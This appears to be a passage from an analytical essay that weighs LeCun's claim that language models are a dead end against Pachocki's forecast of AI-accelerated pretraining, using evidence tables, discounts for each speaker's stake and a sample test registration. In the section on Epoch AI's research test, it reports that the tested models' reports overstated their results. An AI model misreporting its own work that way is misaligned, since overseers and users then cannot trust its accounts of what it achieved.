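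METR does not trust these numbers. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. The people and tasks that AI helped most were therefore probably missing, which would make the time saving look too small. No analysis plan could have corrected this, because the missing work never entered the data. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) uses assumptions chosen to favour large effects and estimates speedups of 5% to 25% in different contexts.

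METR has since tried other methods that require more trust. In May, METR (2026) published a survey about the value of AI tools but called surveys "flawed", because people struggle to answer complex questions about quantities. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa calculated that AI coding tools had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

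The 2025 trial remains good evidence about the programmers and tools it studied. But METR itself thinks that programmers probably gained more from AI by early 2026, so the trial is not evidence that current models slow programmers down by 19%.

### A sample registration

Suppose a researcher who builds world models claims that a leading language model cannot work out a home's layout from a video. The registration below would commit the researcher to a fair test. The model, people and figures are invented.

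No test of limited length can prove that a success rate is zero, so the researcher defines "cannot" as succeeding in fewer than 10% of homes. If the true rate were 10%, the model would succeed in four or fewer of 100 homes about 2% of the time, and in 18 or more about 1% of the time. A result that low or that high is therefore unlikely to mislead by chance. Because the model has three chances to reach 18, the risk of wrongly rejecting the claim is at most about 3%.

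| Field | Entry, registered on 5 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model A can draw a correct floor plan from a phone video in fewer than 10% of homes. The claim covers this version only. |
| Stake | The claimant owns shares in a world-model company. |
| Model | Version A-2026-11-15, as sold to the public. Software checks the version at every request. If it changes, the claimant restarts the test and publishes both sets of results. |
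| Earlier attempts | The claimant tried 12 prompts on two older models, using 30 practice homes. The best prompt produced one correct plan. |
| Elicitation budget | An engineer who expects the model to succeed has ten days, $5,000 and the practice homes to prepare three set-ups. Each set-up may run code and spend up to $10 and 30 minutes per home. |
| Test material | 100 new homes, which volunteers film in late January and keep offline until the test. |
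| Comparator | A surveyor draws 20 of the homes from the same videos, with 30 minutes for each. If fewer than 15 plans are correct, the videos are too poor to support the claim. Any claim that the claimant's own system does better requires testing it on all 100 homes with the same budget. |
| Number of runs | One attempt per home with each set-up, or 300 in total. A run that crashes gets one repeat. A refusal counts as a failure. |
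| Pass mark for a plan | Every room and doorway is in the right place, and every wall is within 15% of its laser-measured length. Two people who do not know who or what drew the plans mark them. |
| Meaning of the results | 18 or more correct plans with any set-up refute the claim. Four or fewer with all three support it. Anything else is inconclusive. |
| Forecasts | The claimant gives an 85% chance that the results will support the claim and a 5% chance that they will refute it. The engineer gives 15% and 60%. |
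| Changes to the plan | The claimant lists every change. If one occurs after testing begins, the paper calls its results exploratory. |
| Publication | The claimant publishes the results and all 300 plans by 31 March 2027, whatever they show. A university archivist receives a copy of each run and will publish them on 1 April if the claimant has not. |

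## Two claims assessed from start to finish

Yann LeCun says that language models are a dead end for human-level AI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests that AI could bring a rapid run of improvements in how companies train language models as soon as 2027. Each man's company gains if people believe him. An outsider can assess both claims by separating each into parts, listing the speaker's stakes and when they arose, checking what can be checked, discounting the rest, and seeing how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

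The discounts below use the same figures for both men. Suppose either man, if he followed the evidence, would make his claim with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. This gives a likelihood ratio of 2, which is modest because nobody has a long record of being right about such questions. The discount depends on c, the chance that he would make the claim regardless of the evidence. A low discount (c = 0.2) reduces the ratio to 1.55, a middle one (0.5) to 1.23 and a high one (0.8) to 1.07. These figures are judgements, as are all starting beliefs and evidence ratios that follow.

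### What LeCun claims

At a conference in Paris in July 2026, LeCun said that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. In Seoul that October he said the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world. IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Korea Herald report, gives his reasons. His argument has four parts:

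1. Today's language models understand the physical world poorly.
2. The cause is their method, because predicting the next word cannot teach a machine how the world works.
3. Scaling them up will therefore not produce human-level AI.
4. World models will.

A listener could accept the first part and reject the other three. The fourth matters most to investors in LeCun's company, but the third is the "dead end" claim. That claim needs a date and a rule about mixed systems before it can be tested. The version assessed here is that no AI system in which a language model does most of the reasoning will, before 2040, match people at nearly all cognitive work and learn new physical jobs about as fast as they do. LeCun did not choose this wording, and a later date would make the claim less likely to be true.

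### LeCun's stake before and after AMI Labs

LeCun held this view before he founded a company based on it. In June 2022, as Meta's chief AI scientist, he published *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which argued that scaling up existing models would not be enough and proposed a machine with a world model at its centre. He told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and then raised a reported $1 billion for AMI Labs in its first funding round, according to Dina.

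LeCun published this belief more than three years before AMI Labs existed, so the company cannot have caused it. His employer in 2022 was also building language models, so the view did not obviously help him at work. But the 2022 paper set out his own theory, and he had spent decades on neural networks that learn from images. He therefore had a strong researcher allegiance before the company gave him a financial stake. That stake could still make him slower to change his mind.

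By 2026, anyone could have predicted what LeCun, as the founder of a world-model company, would say about language models. His statements in July and October therefore add almost nothing to what he said in 2022, and a listener should count them all as one piece of evidence. His investors' support isn't independent evidence either, since they knew his view when they invested.

Some of LeCun's other remarks are about rival companies and have little bearing on the claim. In June he called Elon Musk's xAI "kind of a failure" and warned that AI laboratories face a "big bubble explosion" unless they raise prices (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). In October he called Anthropic's Dario Amodei "deluded" and blamed recent break-ins by AI agents on badly designed containment (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*). Even if he is right about all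 of this, he could be wrong about language models, because a badly run or overpriced company can still use a method that works.

### LeCun's earlier predictions

Several of LeCun's past predictions were specific enough to score.

| Date | Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | No model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. | Wrong. Language models were answering such questions correctly by 2023. |
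| 2023 | Errors build up as a language model writes, so long answers go wrong, and only a major redesign can fix this. | Mostly wrong. |
| March 2024 | AI would not be smarter than any single human in 2025, as Elon Musk had predicted. | Right. |
| January 2025 | Within five years, nobody sensible would use language models as the central part of an AI system. | Open until January 2030. |

The first prediction matters most because it tested the second part of LeCun's argument. He said that no text explains what happens to the object, so a model could not learn it from text. But models have since worked out some physical facts that people rarely write down.

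The 2023 prediction rests on the same reasoning as Lawsen's calculation about Apple's puzzles, that even a tiny error rate per token spoils most long answers. 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis of about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. If each line had ten tokens and any error were fatal, even a 50% chance of success would require an error rate of about four in a billion per token. Models make far more mistakes than that, but a proof-checking program can reject a wrong step and the model can try again. LeCun's argument depends on errors going uncorrected. He could fairly reply that a model with a proof checker is already a partial redesign.

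These four predictions are too few to estimate c, and people are more likely to remember a famous critic's mistakes than his successes. But the predictions do weaken the argument LeCun gave for his claim.

LeCun now accepts that language models do very well at coding and mathematics, which he says involve predictable sequences. He gave up little by conceding this, because OpenAI had published its solution to a Millennium Prize problem the month before. The concession narrows his claim to the physical world, but it also makes the claim harder to test, because a critic can call any task predictable once a language model has mastered it.

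### The argument from robots

In Seoul, LeCun pointed out that no robot can do a job without training for it, and that no car can drive itself everywhere a person can, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. The gap he describes is real, but it is weak evidence about language models in particular. Most self-driving systems are not built around a language model, and nobody has closed the gap with a world model either. We would see the same gap if physical skills were hard for every current method.

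His other argument is about data. In talks, LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes per second. That comes to about 115 trillion bytes. A language model's training text might be 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 90 trillion bytes. The arithmetic is correct, but the number of bytes does not measure how much can be learned from them. Most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, and children who are born blind still learn about space and objects. Developers now train many models on images and video as well as text.

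Two results from November 2026 test the claim about robots more directly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes a humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This is useful work in a real factory, but at that rate the robot would fail about 40 times in 1,000 attempts. Google DeepMind also reported the figure itself, and it covers only one kind of job. Earlier Gemini Robotics models were versions of the Gemini language model with further training on robot data, so LeCun could say the result supports his point about training. His opponents could say that a model built from a language model is doing what he thought language models could not.

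Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm with no robot of its own to promote, tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. The margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points either way, and probably more because there were so few different tasks. A simulation also leaves out worn joints, slippery floors and many other things that make real robots fail. Still, a model that nobody designed mainly for robotics succeeded in most of its attempts, which would be surprising if predicting words taught a machine almost nothing about movement.

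### How far to believe LeCun

The failed predictions and the progress in mathematics and coding count against the "dead end" claim. Together they are perhaps 0.6 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The two robot results might have a ratio of 0.7. The lack of robots that learn as people do supports LeCun slightly, with a ratio of 1.2. The product of these ratios is about 0.5, so the evidence roughly halves the odds that LeCun is right.

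| Starting belief in the claim (all figures are judgements) | After the evidence | With LeCun's word, low discount | Middle discount | High discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 14% | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 50% | 34% | 44% | 38% | 35% |
| 75% | 60% | 70% | 65% | 62% |

The middle discount seems about right, because LeCun's early statement supports a smaller discount and his long commitment to a rival theory supports a larger one. A listener who began undecided would then give the claim a 38% probability.

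The choice of discount makes less difference than the other assumptions. Going from a low discount to a high one changes that listener's answer by nine points, whereas starting at 75% instead of 25% changes it by 48. The strength of the evidence also matters more than the discount. The answer of 38% at the middle discount assumes that the evidence halves the odds. It would be 55% if the evidence favoured neither side and 24% if the evidence cut the odds to a quarter. Someone who disagrees with the 38% should therefore examine the evidence from robots and mathematics before the discount for LeCun's shares.

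### What OpenAI published

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published measurements of pretraining loss and a forecast. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The tester takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability, does the same for every other token, and averages the results.

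OpenAI measured loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. An unreleased model has reached 0.732, according to 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 40%, the models that succeeded at mathematics 47% and the unreleased model 48%.

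The forecast is based on an analogy with mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before they began solving them one after another, at a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki wrote that a similar rush of results could "conceivably" come in pretraining research as soon as 2027. He also expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70.

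"Conceivably" commits Pachocki to very little, since someone who thought the chance was 5% could use the word too. Outsiders could check the claim that, by the end of 2027, AI systems will have devised at least three pretraining methods that each cut by a third the computing power needed to reach a given loss. This claim is stronger than what he wrote, and its thresholds are invented, but without thresholds nobody could tell whether the avalanche had arrived.

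### What Pachocki and OpenAI gain

A forecast of rapid progress helps OpenAI raise money and recruit staff. Pachocki joined the company early in his career, so unlike LeCun he has no long public record that predates his stake. He also proposes that developers agree not to pass certain levels of loss until they can better understand and monitor their models. Such limits would restrain OpenAI, but they would also stop rivals from overtaking it.

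Some features of the post make the measurements more credible. Pachocki acknowledges that they show competitors where OpenAI stands, and they include an embarrassing period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining loss barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A company inventing data to impress investors would probably not have included such a period, although it does make the later improvement look more dramatic.

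Pachocki has made one earlier forecast that can now be checked. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, he told reporters to expect "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. GPT-6 followed within months and did far better on many tests, so he was right. But "significant" is vague, and he had probably seen early results from the next models. The forecast is therefore better evidence that he knows what OpenAI will release soon than that he can predict a change in how research works.

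### Why the loss began to fall faster

METR researchers fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The calculation leaves out the unreleased model. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

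METR did the arithmetic independently, but it used OpenAI's numbers. Nobody outside the company can repeat the measurements, so a reader might apply the usual discount for an unchecked result. Taking a third off the recent rate still leaves it 4.7 times as fast as the old one, and taking off half leaves it 3.5 times as fast.

A problem with the measurement could be harder to correct. The sample of code is small, as OpenAI admits, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change the loss even if the model is no better. But the acceleration came two years later, so that change cannot easily explain it.

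Even if the loss did fall that fast, AI may not be the reason. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Two years of ordinary human research would then have taken effect all at once, together with computing power the company had not been able to use well. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has described GPT-5.5 as the result of two years of research, which fits this explanation. If this explanation is right, the fast improvement may end once OpenAI has caught up. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against computing power. That would help, because a better method should reduce the loss without more computing power.

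The loss also measures only part of what a model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, a difference due mostly to reinforcement learning. Two broad capability indices show no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss. To explain this mismatch, METR researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use long outputs (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

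Anthropic has since published its own loss curve, which also falls over time. The accompanying article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), calls loss an excellent research tool but describes drawbacks to using it to set limits. A second company's data make it more plausible that pretraining is still improving, but they do not show that AI is causing the improvement at OpenAI.

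The next few measurements should help show whether the recent rate is continuing. At that rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 by about February 2027, while at the old rate it would not reach 0.70 until spring 2028. A slowdown would not necessarily count against Pachocki, though, because developers might have agreed to the limits he proposed.

### Can AI invent a training method?

The forecast depends on AI being able to find better training methods, and Epoch AI has tested a version of that ability. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to improve on a standard way of training a language model. They had to match the performance of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The tested models had never seen the paper that introduced it, and they could use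 a different technique if it worked as well.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Both models' reports overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully matching the human method, but they had already been exposed to it, so their results are weaker evidence about models' ability to invent.

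This is good evidence that AI could not do such research alone in mid-2026, but there are three reasons not to treat it as refuting the forecast. First, the comparator improves a later stage of training, not pretraining. Second, the test covers only one technique, and a human team asked to match one particular paper might also fail. Third, the models that had not seen the technique were older than GPT-6.2, while Pachocki's forecast is about 2027 models.

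OpenAI's internal evidence is more favourable. 虎嗅网 reports that the success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Discounting that 23-point gain by a third for OpenAI's stake leaves about 15 points, which is still a large improvement in seven months. Some researchers also said that a key idea behind GPT-6.2's pretraining came from discussions with Codex, the company's coding tool. Those researchers have a stake in their own account, and even the programmers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged how much AI had helped them.

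The analogy with mathematics has a weakness. A computer can check a proof with little compute, so a model can try thousands of ideas and keep the one that works. Testing a pretraining idea means training a model, and some ideas help only at a large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. An AI system that ran only small experiments might discard it. Davidson thinks this problem will probably not slow progress much, because companies seem to measure their methods every few months at whatever scale they have reached. But the problem suggests that good ideas would arrive less suddenly than proofs did.

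Research also involves more than having ideas. In November, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. But AI may not need an avalanche in pretraining to transform AI research. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*) think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman researchers. Their organisation is known for predicting very fast progress, so it has a stake in that view. If they are right, Pachocki's forecast could fail as stated even if his broader expectation of rapid progress came true.

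### How far to believe the forecast

A starting probability of 20% seems reasonable for a demanding claim with a deadline about a year away. OpenAI's loss data and internal figures support the claim, but human research could have produced much of the improvement, so a ratio of 1.4 is enough. The recent surge in AI's contribution to mathematics shows that its contribution to a field can grow suddenly, and might have a ratio of 1.5. Epoch's tests count against the claim, with a ratio of 0.7. Multiplying the three ratios gives about 1.5.

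| Starting belief in the claim (all figures are judgements) | After the evidence | With Pachocki's word, low discount | Middle discount | High discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 17% | 15% |
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 31% | 28% |
| 40% | 49% | 60% | 55% | 51% |

The middle discount again seems about right. Pachocki has a large stake and no track record from before he had it, but he worded the forecast cautiously and published data that partly embarrassed his company. The result is 31%, which again depends more on the starting belief than on the discount.

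Pachocki may deserve more credit than LeCun because he has access to unreleased models. If his probability of making the claim were 0.8 when it is true and 0.2 when it is false, the middle discount would give 36% instead of 31%. His caution is a reason to give him less credit, because people call many things conceivable that never happen.

### How much rests on trust

The two answers rely to different degrees on figures that only a company could verify. The table below separates these figures from evidence that outsiders can check. For LeCun's claim, the company figure is Google DeepMind's 96%. Without it, the ratio for the robot results would be about 0.8 instead of 0.7.

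| Belief after each step (all figures are judgements) | Language models are a dead end | Pretraining avalanche by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 50% | 20% |
| Add evidence that outsiders can check | 37% | 21% |
| Add figures that only a company could verify | 34% | 27% |
| Add the speaker's word, at the middle discount | 38% | 31% |

Most of the case against LeCun's claim comes from public evidence, such as computer-checked proofs and tests of models anyone can buy. A listener who trusted neither LeCun nor Google DeepMind would end up at 37%, almost the same figure as someone who gave both some weight.

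Nearly all of the increase in a listener's confidence in OpenAI's forecast comes from trusting what OpenAI reports about itself. A listener who set those reports aside would keep their estimate at about 21%. The forecast could still be right, and the best evidence about a company's research is usually inside the company. But OpenAI could reduce the need for trust by letting an outside group measure its models' loss and by publishing how much computing power each model used. Epoch AI could also repeat its test with a newer model and a pretraining method that the model has not seen. If that model matched the human researchers, the result would be much stronger evidence for the forecast than any statement from Pachocki.
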